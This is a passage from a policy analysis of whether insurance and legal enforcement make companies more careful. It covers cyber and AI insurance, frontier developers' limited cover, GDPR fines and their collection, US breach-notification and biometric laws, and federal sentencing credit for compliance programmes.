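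Insurers also struggled to tell good security from bad. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. Insurers kept using questionnaires partly because a more intrusive assessment would have annoyed clients and brokers. Because they couldn't measure a client's risk, they based most premiums on the client's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount.

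The most troubling part of the account is that insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack, and some of those lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record. That protected the client in court but deprived the insurer of the evidence it needed to work out which safeguards prevent attacks. CSIS also reports the criticism that insurers helped finance ransomware by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

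The argument that cyber insurers make companies safer rests mainly on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An article in Tech Policy Press credits insurers with making it standard in the 2010s, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, along with other common controls. But large technology companies and regulators were promoting it too, so we can't tell from its spread alone how much insurers contributed. Insurers should also find it among the easiest precautions to enforce because it is cheap and specific, and frontier AI developers have few precautions like that.

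### AI cover in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it. Trout found in 2025 that insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. The policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions apply to many of the severe risks that frontier AI safety commitments address.

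Insurers have since started to exclude more AI risks. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for American general liability policies on 1 January 2026, and according to CSIS, more than 60 insurers applied to state regulators for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG, which obtained one, has said it has no current plans to use it.

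According to CSIS, the exclusions slow the adoption of AI because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Their effect on safety is more mixed. A company that loses its cover has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to be careful if it is solvent. But the public loses the inspections a good insurer might have carried out, and victims of an insolvent company lose the compensation its insurer would have paid.

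Insurers have reason to hesitate to cover AI. CSIS gives examples of AI losses ranging from an award of 812 Canadian dollars against Air Canada over its chatbot's false advice to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, so there is no typical loss to base a premium on. One faulty model could also hurt thousands of clients at once, while insurers rely on few clients having losses at the same time. And developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, so insurers can't examine them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that the market was left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

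A small specialist market is trying to do better, and some of its policies come closer to the optimists' model:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if an AI system's error rate is worse than a level that the insurer and client agreed in advance.
- Armilla covers failures such as invented answers, up to $25 million per client.
- Beazley asks structured questions about how a client governs its AI before agreeing to cover it.
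- AIUC insures up to $50 million per client and has written an audit standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

An insurer that both writes the audit standard and pays for accidents has good reason to make the audit informative. But it also wants to sell policies, and an easy audit sells more of them. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether this kind of outside verification will turn into box-ticking. It will take years of claims to find out.

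AIUC has close ties to the field it insures. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, two of the company's co-founders disclose that one of them sits on the board of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and that the other sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to work at Anthropic. These ties bring technical expertise that cyber insurers lacked, but they also make the founders less than neutral judges of whether AI insurance works.

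These products mostly cover ordinary failures at businesses that use AI, such as a customer service agent misquoting prices. A $50 million limit is useful to those businesses, but it gives the insurer almost no stake in whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

### Frontier developers and self-insurance

OpenAI has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report from October 2025 that CSIS cites. The lawsuits against it involve claims in the billions. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged the policy, said insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover providers of frontier models.

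Before selling shares to the public, a company files a document called an S-1 with American regulators. In its S-1, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic tells investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' cover is rising.

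Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so they tend to list every risk they can think of. But this one is consistent with what brokers say, and the copyright settlement had already exceeded the company's insurance cover.

A rich developer still has reason to care about liability when it is uninsured. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves. In 2025 he grouped Anthropic separately, with start-ups that had much smaller revenues and few physical assets, but its finances changed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, although it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

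A developer with that much money has a strong financial reason to avoid a $20 billion accident, with or without an insurer, but it could not pay the full damages for a much larger one. In the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for harm that exceeds both a developer's assets and any plausible insurance policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. CSIS describes a captive as a partition of the company's own balance sheet. A captive sets money aside for victims, but nobody outside the company has to examine the risk unless the captive passes some of it on to a reinsurer.

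Developers also push liability onto their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, except in intellectual property claims. A business that loses money because of a faulty model may therefore recover very little, though someone who never signed the contract can still sue OpenAI.

### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

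A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, but Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on advice to California about frontier AI, that this would achieve little without clear liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm to other people has no reason to insure against it. Forcing it to buy a policy doesn't help much, because the insurer bases the premium on what it expects to pay, not on the harm the company is likely to do. If only 1% of claims succeeded in the invented example, full cover for a careless developer would cost about $400,000 a year instead of $16 million, and no insurer would demand a $10 million test to save that.

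Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even if developers were clearly liable. Liability gives insurers a reason to reduce risk, but they also need the data and access to do it. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to make companies report AI incidents, which would supply some of the missing data.

Some proposals would make payouts depend less on lawsuits. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. The developer would make regular payments to investors, who would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The size of those payments would put a market price on the risk. But investors who each hold a small share of a bond have less reason than a single large insurer to inspect the developer.

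Trout favours a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks. It would encourage a few major developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A single insurer would not have to relax its standards to keep clients, and each developer would have a reason to worry about the others' carelessness, since it would share the cost of their claims. The mandate would also forbid developers to rely on captive insurers that cover only their owner. Trout thinks a broad mandate with low coverage limits would be worse, because companies already have enough reason to prevent ordinary accidents.

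The model for such schemes is nuclear power. Private insurers refused to cover American reactors at any price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. Reactor owners must buy private insurance. Under a 1975 amendment, if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too. The law also caps the industry's total liability, which weakens the deterrent against the worst accidents.

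The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for similar compulsory insurance for AI companies. CSIS objects that America has only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites, and that a nuclear accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This is a serious problem for a scheme that covers everyone who uses AI. It matters less if only frontier developers must insure, because they are fewer than reactor owners and just as easy to find, although insurers would still have to trace each loss to a model.

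The nuclear precedent is better evidence that compulsory insurance can provide money for victims than that it prevents accidents. A federal agency licenses and inspects the insured reactors and can shut them down, so their safety record can't show what insurers would have achieved alone.

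## Data protection: fines, private suits and safe harbours compared

Data protection is easier to study than nuclear safety, because legislatures have enforced much the same duty, keeping personal data safe, in several ways. European authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody steals the data. American states mostly make companies announce breaches, and some also require notice to a state regulator or let customers sue. Ohio shields companies from some lawsuits if they follow a recognized security standard. Illinois and Texas have similar laws on fingerprints and face scans, but individuals can sue under the Illinois law, while only the state can enforce the Texas one.

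Data security also resembles AI safety in that outsiders rarely see a company's precautions. Customers can read a privacy policy but can't check who has access to the database.

### Fines and the factors that change them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, enforces security duties directly through fines. Article 32 requires organizations to protect personal data with measures that match the risk. National authorities can fine a company that breaches this article up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double for breaches of the law's basic principles, which also include security.

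Precautions matter again when the authority decides whether to fine a company and how much. Under Article 83(2), it must consider, among other things, how careless the company was, which security measures it had in place, whether it has broken the rules before, whether it reported the problem itself, and whether it followed an approved code of conduct or held an approved certificate.

National authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a common method. The authority identifies the conduct at issue and picks a starting amount based on the seriousness of the breach and the company's turnover. It then raises or lowers that amount for the company's past or present behaviour. Finally, it checks the result against the legal maximum and asks whether the fine is proportionate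 and large enough to deter.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion breaks one of the basic principles. The maximum fine is €400 million, and for a breach of medium seriousness the guidelines suggest starting at 10% to 20% of that. If the authority starts at €60 million and adds a quarter for neglected security, the neglect costs the company €15 million. The guidelines don't fix a percentage for each factor, so the company can't calculate the increase in advance. In a note on JD Supra, a law firm said it expected the draft version of the method to push fines for companies with large revenues towards the upper end of the scale.

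The guidelines treat ordinary precautions as something the law already requires, so an authority should lower the fine only in exceptional cases where the company did more than its duty.

Because poor security is both a breach and an aggravating factor, researchers can't easily tell which of the two leads companies to improve it. Codes of conduct and certificates are a cleaner test because they are voluntary. A company that ignores them breaks no rule and only gives up a possible reduction in a future fine. In *Unlocking growth*, Decarolis and Firullo (2025) reviewed the economic research on the GDPR, interviewed industry experts, and concluded that codes and certificates remain underused across industries. In theory, a weak mitigating factor would have this result, but companies may also have had few codes to join, since Decarolis and Firullo ask authorities to make adopting them easier.

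### Damages claims under the GDPR

People can also sue under Article 82, which gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR a right to compensation. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, describe fines and damages as complementary, with fines meant to prevent breaches and damages meant to compensate individuals.

A European claimant has an easier task than the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a claimant must show damage from a GDPR breach, but that the damage need not be serious. A well-founded fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can count as damage. The court also ruled that the company must prove its security was appropriate, which relieves the claimant of one of the hardest parts of a negligence case.

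Individual awards are small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be fair for a Facebook user who had lost control of personal data. At that rate, a company that leaked a million people's data would pay €100 million if everyone claimed successfully, but €1 million if only 1% did. Deterrence therefore depends largely on whether lawyers or consumer groups can combine the claims. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) warns companies about compensation claims that follow a regulator's penalty, but its headline figures cover only fines and breach notices.

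### Fines imposed and fines paid

European authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024. According to DLA Piper, this brought the total since 2018 to €7.1 billion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €4.04 billion of that, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

Companies have paid almost none of the Irish fines. Foxe, in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*, gives the figures by the year in which the commission imposed the fine:

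| Year of fine | Imposed | Paid by early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | Over €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the total.

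This makes the fines look weaker than they are. Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine until a court has confirmed it, and most of the large ones are under appeal. The commission told Foxe that it considers none of them uncollectable. The companies have postponed payment, but they will still have to pay unless they win their appeals.

The delays are long even before an appeal starts. In September 2026 the commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). By November Google had gone to court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). LinkedIn has been contesting a €310 million fine since October 2024, and two years later the two sides were still arguing over preliminary issues, which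 Ireland's Supreme Court will now consider (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

If Google pays the €403 million in 2029, nine years after the conduct ended, a 10% annual discount rate makes it equivalent to about €171 million in 2020, which is still a large sum.

Regulators can also order a company to stop a practice, which may matter more to the company than the fine. In April 2025 the Irish commission fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the fine but told the commission to reconsider the order, and the ruling lets the transfers continue in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, describes the order as the part TikTok cares about commercially.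 A rule that only increases another penalty does not give an authority the power to make such an order.

### What companies changed

The total fines issued under the GDPR can't show whether it works, because there would be no fines if every company obeyed it or if nobody enforced it. Researchers have to measure what companies do instead.

For *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (2024), Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato collected more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German companies posted between 2014 and 2021. The GDPR requires a policy to disclose specific facts, such as how long the company keeps data, and to use clear and plain language. An inspector can check the disclosures against a list, but people can disagree about whether the language is plain.

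They theorize that companies concentrate on the requirements whose violations an inspector is more likely to catch. In their model, meeting each requirement costs the company money, and the company loses the whole value of its policy if the regulator finds a violation. A regulator with little money can check only one requirement, and violations of the disclosure rule are easier to prove. The model therefore predicts better compliance with the disclosure rule than with the plain language rule.

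The policies fit this prediction. After the GDPR they covered about 50% more topics, and a measure of how much they disclosed rose by about 80%. Readability hardly changed, declining slightly on one index and improving slightly on another. The first index equals 180 minus the average number of words per sentence, minus 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. A policy averaging 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores 38, and scores below 50 count as difficult.

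Stronger enforcement seems to have helped with readability, the rule that is hard to check. German states all apply the same data protection law, but each funds its own authority. In 2018 their budgets ranged from less than €0.25 to more than €1.50 per resident. Readability declined less in states with better-funded authorities, but companies there did not disclose more. Companies also did better on readability in industries where the British regulator had taken action before.

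The study has no comparison group of companies outside the GDPR, so other trends may have contributed to the overall rise in disclosure. The comparison between states is better evidence that enforcement matters. But both results concern documents, and a company can fully describe how it uses data and still store it carelessly.

Outsiders can observe some conduct directly, such as which other companies' tracking software a website loads. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, and only the cuts to advertising suppliers, the category regulators examined most closely, had lasted.

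Cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking, changed in a similar way. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) found that the share of European websites with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the GDPR took effect. But *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 British websites that used popular consent software and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

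Many websites improved their cookie banners when threatened with enforcement. In 2021 the privacy group noyb sent more than 500 companies draft complaints about their banners and gave them a month to respond. It reported that the companies fixed 42% of the violations in that time, though most did not fix everything, and it filed 422 formal complaints. At the end of 2021, France's regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It also threatened to fine each company €100,000 a day if it had not fixed this within three months. Google announced a "reject all" button in April 2022.

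The French case favoured the regulator more than the Irish ones did. The violation was publicly visible and the remedy was specific. The regulator also acted under a separate law on electronic communications, so it did not have to leave the case to Ireland.

Companies therefore don't comply just because a violation is visible. Anyone could see the faulty banners of 2020, yet most stayed online until a regulator or complainant pursued them. Visibility helps mainly by making enforcement easier. A duty to publish the results of a named AI safety test would be easier to enforce for the same reason.

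Decarolis and Firullo add that small companies often fail to comply because authorities rarely check them, while larger competitors bear the full cost. Amazon funded their work, and they interviewed technology firms, which have an interest in this conclusion. The German policies show that small companies respond when compliance is cheap, since disclosure rose sharply in a sample where more than 60% of the companies had fewer than ten employees.

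### Why studies of American breach laws disagree

Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when an intruder obtains their data. States can penalize a company directly for staying silent, but these laws enforce security only indirectly. A company may protect its data better because it fears that announcing a breach will drive away customers or bring lawsuits and investigations. Notification can also reduce harm without any improvement in security, since people who know about a breach can watch their bank accounts.

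Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, counted the identity theft reports the Federal Trade Commission received from each state. The study refines difference-in-differences, the method Zabinski and Black used for damage caps. For each state that changed its law, Kesari built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of other states that had nearly the same trend in reports before the change.

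| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
| State's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Private right to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required if encrypted data and its key are both stolen | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

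Notifying a regulator appears to be almost three times as effective as letting customers sue. This fits the view that officials can act on information that individual victims can't use. But the main results table has no margins of error, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The effect of the private right to sue also varied a lot between states, and reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after they adopted it.

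The comparison is not a fair test of negligence suits either, because these provisions mostly let customers sue over late or missing notice, not over the poor security that allowed the breach. When customers did sue, judges often dismissed claims based only on anxiety about future misuse.

The figures also don't show that companies improved their security. Kesari groups notice to regulators with the provisions that help consumers limit the damage, and accepts that the method can't identify the exact mechanism. Officials may have helped victims protect themselves while companies left their security unchanged.

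Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used breach reports collected since 2005 by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse to compare states as they adopted laws at different times. They found no change in the number of breaches or records exposed from 2005 to 2019. The result was the same for different types of law, including those with a private right to sue. Identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010, consistent with an earlier estimate of a 6.1% drop, but they found no lasting effect over the whole period.

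Vaaler and Greenwood describe their estimates as precise, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that notification laws make more breaches public. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public learns of half of them. If a new law cuts breaches to 80 but makes 62.5% of them public, a researcher who counts public breaches will find 50 both before and after the law, even though actual breaches fell by a fifth.

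Companies that operate nationally also complicate both studies. A notification law normally protects a state's residents, wherever the company is based. Once California passed its law in 2002, a retailer in Ohio with Californian customers had to obey it. If the retailer improved its security for everyone, Ohio would benefit before passing its own law, and a comparison between the two states would understate the law's effect.

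Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, found a way to reduce both problems. Websites often reveal which version of server software they run, and old versions contain known weaknesses. The study collected this information for 213,810 companies from the Internet Archive's records. To estimate the effect of the California law, it compared companies in California with companies in states that don't border it, using only industries whose customers live nearby, such as restaurants and nursing homes. After these exclusions, the main estimate rests on about 14,000 to 15,000 websites that used Apache software.

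The law had a small effect. It made the software that companies in California ran about ten days newer, when the average age was more than nineteen months. That is an improvement of 1.7%, or 2.7% under another assumption about sites that hid their version. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by roughly 7% to 8%. The study found no clear effect among users of Microsoft's software, but those sites revealed only major versions, so the data would have missed most updates.

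Running software that is ten days newer would prevent very few breaches. In the study's model, a busy health company's yearly chance of a publicized hack is about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. At that rate, ten days lowers the chance by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point. An effect this small is consistent with Vaaler and Greenwood finding no change in breaches. Companies may have improved in other ways, but updating software is among the cheapest improvements they could have made.

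The response may be weak partly because customers don't punish companies for breaches. In 2014 the retailer Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit card sales at 302 of its stores for twenty weeks around the disclosure. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, with 114 that did not. They found no drop in sales at the stores with a nearby rival.

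Their sales estimate has a margin of error of about 18% in either direction, which is too wide to settle the matter. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The data cover only one retailer over a few months, but they suggest that managers have little reason to fear losing customers.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Breach notification probably helped some victims avoid identity theft, at least in the early years, and it made companies slightly more diligent. Kesari's results suggest that requiring notice to a regulator works better than allowing suits over late notice, but no study has shown that either made companies much more secure.

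### Safe harbours for good security

Most notification laws contain a narrow safe harbour under which a company that loses encrypted data usually doesn't have to tell anyone. This seems to change conduct. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more data in states with such an exemption. But they found no resulting fall in publicized data losses. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment even rose, perhaps because encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the password.

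Many laws did not say whether the exemption still applied if a thief took the encryption key along with the data, so a company could qualify for it while its customers had no protection. Closing this loophole produced the largest reduction in Kesari's table. A safe harbour can thus encourage companies to adopt a precaution without making sure it works.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 goes much further. A company sued in tort over a data breach can defend itself by proving that it followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract. The act is an almost pure example of indirect enforcement, because the legislature stated that it sets no minimum standard and creates no liability for companies that choose not to take part.

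Several states have followed with versions that offer more or less protection:

- Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) created similar defences.
- Connecticut (2021) protects companies that follow a recognized framework only from punitive damages.
- Texas (2025) does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and asks less of the smallest ones.
- Tennessee (2024) restricts class actions over breaches unless the company was at least grossly negligent, and does not require it to follow any framework.

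Florida's legislature passed a safe harbour too, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

No published evaluation appears to show how many companies adopted a framework because of these laws, or whether breaches fell. Companies don't register for the protection and need to mention it only if they are sued, so researchers can't count participants. A survey of security practices in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018 could have helped. That comparison would be hard to reconstruct now, because large companies follow these frameworks for customers and insurers anyway.

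In theory, the defence should have a modest effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% yearly chance of a breach that leads to a $5 million tort judgment, and that the defence would defeat half of such claims. The protection is then worth $50,000 a year, which may not pay for a single security specialist. That could persuade a company that had nearly met the standard to finish the work, but it would give a careless company little reason to start.

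### Face scans in Illinois and Texas

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that claimants don't need to have suffered harm beyond the violation itself. The duty is therefore directly sanctioned, even though private people enforce it.

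Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, at least five times what an individual can claim in Illinois. But Texas did not bring its first case, against Meta, until February 2022, so for thirteen years the expected cost of breaking the law was close to zero.

By that time, individuals in Illinois had sued many companies, and Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million over its photo tagging. Texas later reached larger settlements with Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion, and Google, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion in a deal that also covered location tracking and private browsing. Private enforcement made penalties more likely, but state enforcement, though late, produced larger ones.

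Private enforcement can also create excessive liability. In 2023 the Illinois court ruled that a company commits a separate violation every time it scans the same person. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees used fingerprints to view their pay slips, estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans. At $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could recover at most $47.5 million.

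Some companies changed what they do. In November 2021, after the Illinois settlement and before Texas sued, Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide and promised to delete more than a billion people's face data. Facebook was also under pressure from regulators and the public, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. The link to litigation is clearer for the face recognition company Clearview AI, which settled another Illinois case in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

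Other companies withheld products or features. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes faces, in Illinois. Google switched off face recognition on Nest cameras in Illinois but left it on in Texas, which later sued Google over it. After Texas began enforcing its law, companies started to treat the two states alike. Meta turned off some face filters in both states in May 2022, three months after Texas sued it, and Amazon excluded both when it introduced face recognition for Ring doorbells in 2025.

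One earlier case doesn't fit this pattern. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings. It withheld the feature in Texas as well as Illinois, even though Texas had never enforced its law. Google's lawyers evidently took the penalty in the statute seriously anyway.

These examples are anecdotes, and journalists are more likely to report a missing product than a new consent form. Neither law bans face recognition, so a company that withdraws a product has decided that asking for consent is too costly or too risky. Meta said in 2022 that it would bring the filters back for users who opted in, which is closer to what the legislators wanted.

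## Corporate compliance programmes and safety inspections

Since November 1991, the US Organizational Sentencing Guidelines have lowered the fine for a company convicted of a federal crime if it had an effective compliance programme. Such a programme consists of the rules, training, hotlines and audits that a company uses to keep its employees within the law. A company that has no programme and commits no crime faces no penalty under the guidelines, so they enforce the precaution only indirectly.

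### How a programme lowers the fine

The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, first considered the economists' approach of basing fines on the harm and the chance of detection. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) explains that this proved unworkable, partly because nobody had reliable figures on how often authorities detect each crime. The Commission instead borrowed from the defence industry, where 55 contractors had promised in the 1980s to adopt ethics codes, training and hotlines after a whistleblower exposed overbilling and kickbacks. This largely kept federal regulators away. Business groups lobbied hard for guidelines that would reward such programmes.

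A judge begins with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain from the crime, the loss the crime caused and the amount listed for the offence. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at five points. The table shows what changes the score and how often each change applied between 1992 and 2021, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022).

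| Fact about the company | Points | Share of organizations sentenced under the fine rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers took part in the crime or tolerated it | +1 to +5, depending on size | 58.3% |
| Similar misconduct in the past | +1 or +2 | 2.4% |
| Violated a court order or probation | +1 or +2 | 0.9% |
| Obstructed justice | +3 | 6.1% |
| Had an effective compliance programme | −3 | 0.5% |
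| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 | 1.5% |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | −2 | 54.6% |
| Only accepted responsibility | −1 | 28.9% |

The final score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers that the judge may apply to the base fine. Suppose the base fine is $10 million and nothing in the table applies. The score is then five, which has multipliers of 1 and 2, so the fine is between $10 million and $20 million. An effective programme lowers the score to two, which has multipliers of 0.4 and 0.8, and so cuts both ends of the range by 60%, to $4 million and $8 million.

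Self-reporting reduces the fine more than a compliance programme does. If the same company had no programme but reported the crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility, its score would fall to zero and its fine to between $500,000 and $2 million. The guidelines treat every score of zero or less alike, so a programme would not reduce this fine further, though it might have helped the company discover the crime in time to report it.

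A company usually loses the credit for its programme if senior managers took part in the crime or if it delayed reporting what it knew. The Commission relaxed the rule on managers' involvement for small organizations in 2004 and for others in 2010.

The guidelines also contain a mild penalty for having no programme. Judges must put a convicted company on probation if it has at least 50 employees and no effective programme. Since 2000, courts have ordered about a fifth of sentenced organizations to set up a programme.

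### Eleven credits in thirty years

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between 1992 and 2021, and only 11 received credit for an effective compliance programme. The credit was available only to the 2,421 organizations to which courts applied the fine rules, which exclude environmental crimes, most food and drug crimes, and import and export crimes. A company convicted of illegal pollution therefore gets no reduction under these rules, although pollution is more relevant to safety duties than fraud is.

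Having a programme was rarely enough to earn the credit. Grilli and colleagues report that 89.6% of organizations had no programme, while 398 had one of some kind. Of those 398, 11 (less than 3%) received the credit, although some of the others had committed crimes for which no credit was available.

Critics can argue from these figures that the incentive is too remote to matter. The median fine was $100,000, so a 60% reduction would typically save a company $60,000. In 2021 courts sentenced 90 organizations in a country with roughly six million companies with employees. At that rate, an average company has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of being sentenced in a given year, and the expected value of the reduction is about 90 cents a year. A large bank or drug company has far more at stake, but even it benefits only if it is convicted and then persuades a judge that its programme was effective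 despite failing to stop the crime.

Defenders reply that companies with good programmes seldom reach a sentencing hearing, so they seldom appear in the sentencing figures. They may commit fewer crimes, and prosecutors may give them credit earlier. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Under a policy that the department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem will avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances.

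Krawiec, though a critic of compliance programmes, agrees that the number of credits is a poor measure of the guidelines' influence. Large companies usually negotiate a settlement, and their programmes affect its terms. Most organizations that courts sentence are small businesses. They cannot afford an elaborate programme, and their senior managers often took part in the crime. About 70% of sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and only 6.4% had 1,000 or more.

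The guidelines also seem to have spread compliance programmes well beyond the companies that prosecutors investigate. In a 2000 survey of corporate ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organization's commitment to ethics. The officers were not neutral, since the guidelines had helped to create their profession.

The defenders are probably right that companies respond to more than the reduction at sentencing. But the Commission's figures don't show that programmes prevent crime. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Commission, suggest that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecution, because so few sentenced organizations had one. To support that, they would need to know how many companies that were not sentenced had one. If 90% of similar small businesses also have no programme, the sentenced companies are not unusual in lacking one.

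The recent trend is also a problem for the defenders. The share of sentenced organizations with a compliance programme stayed below 20% every year until 2018, then reached 58% in 2021. Programmes may have spread to companies that commit crimes anyway, or prosecutors may have begun to charge a different mix of companies.

To find out whether good programmes prevent crime, researchers would have to assess companies' programmes first and then look for violations without relying on prosecutors, for example through random audits. Testing whether prosecutors give credit earlier would require records of the cases that prosecutors settled or dropped, including an assessment of each company's programme. If prosecutors treated companies with better programmes more leniently for similar crimes, the defenders would be right about that part of the incentive.

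Because the sentencing discount excluded environmental crimes, its effect can be tested. If the discount led companies to adopt compliance programmes, their efforts against fraud and price-fixing should have grown faster after 1991 than their efforts against pollution. The comparison is only useful until 1995, when the Environmental Protection Agency began offering its own reductions for self-policing.

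### Britain's complete defence

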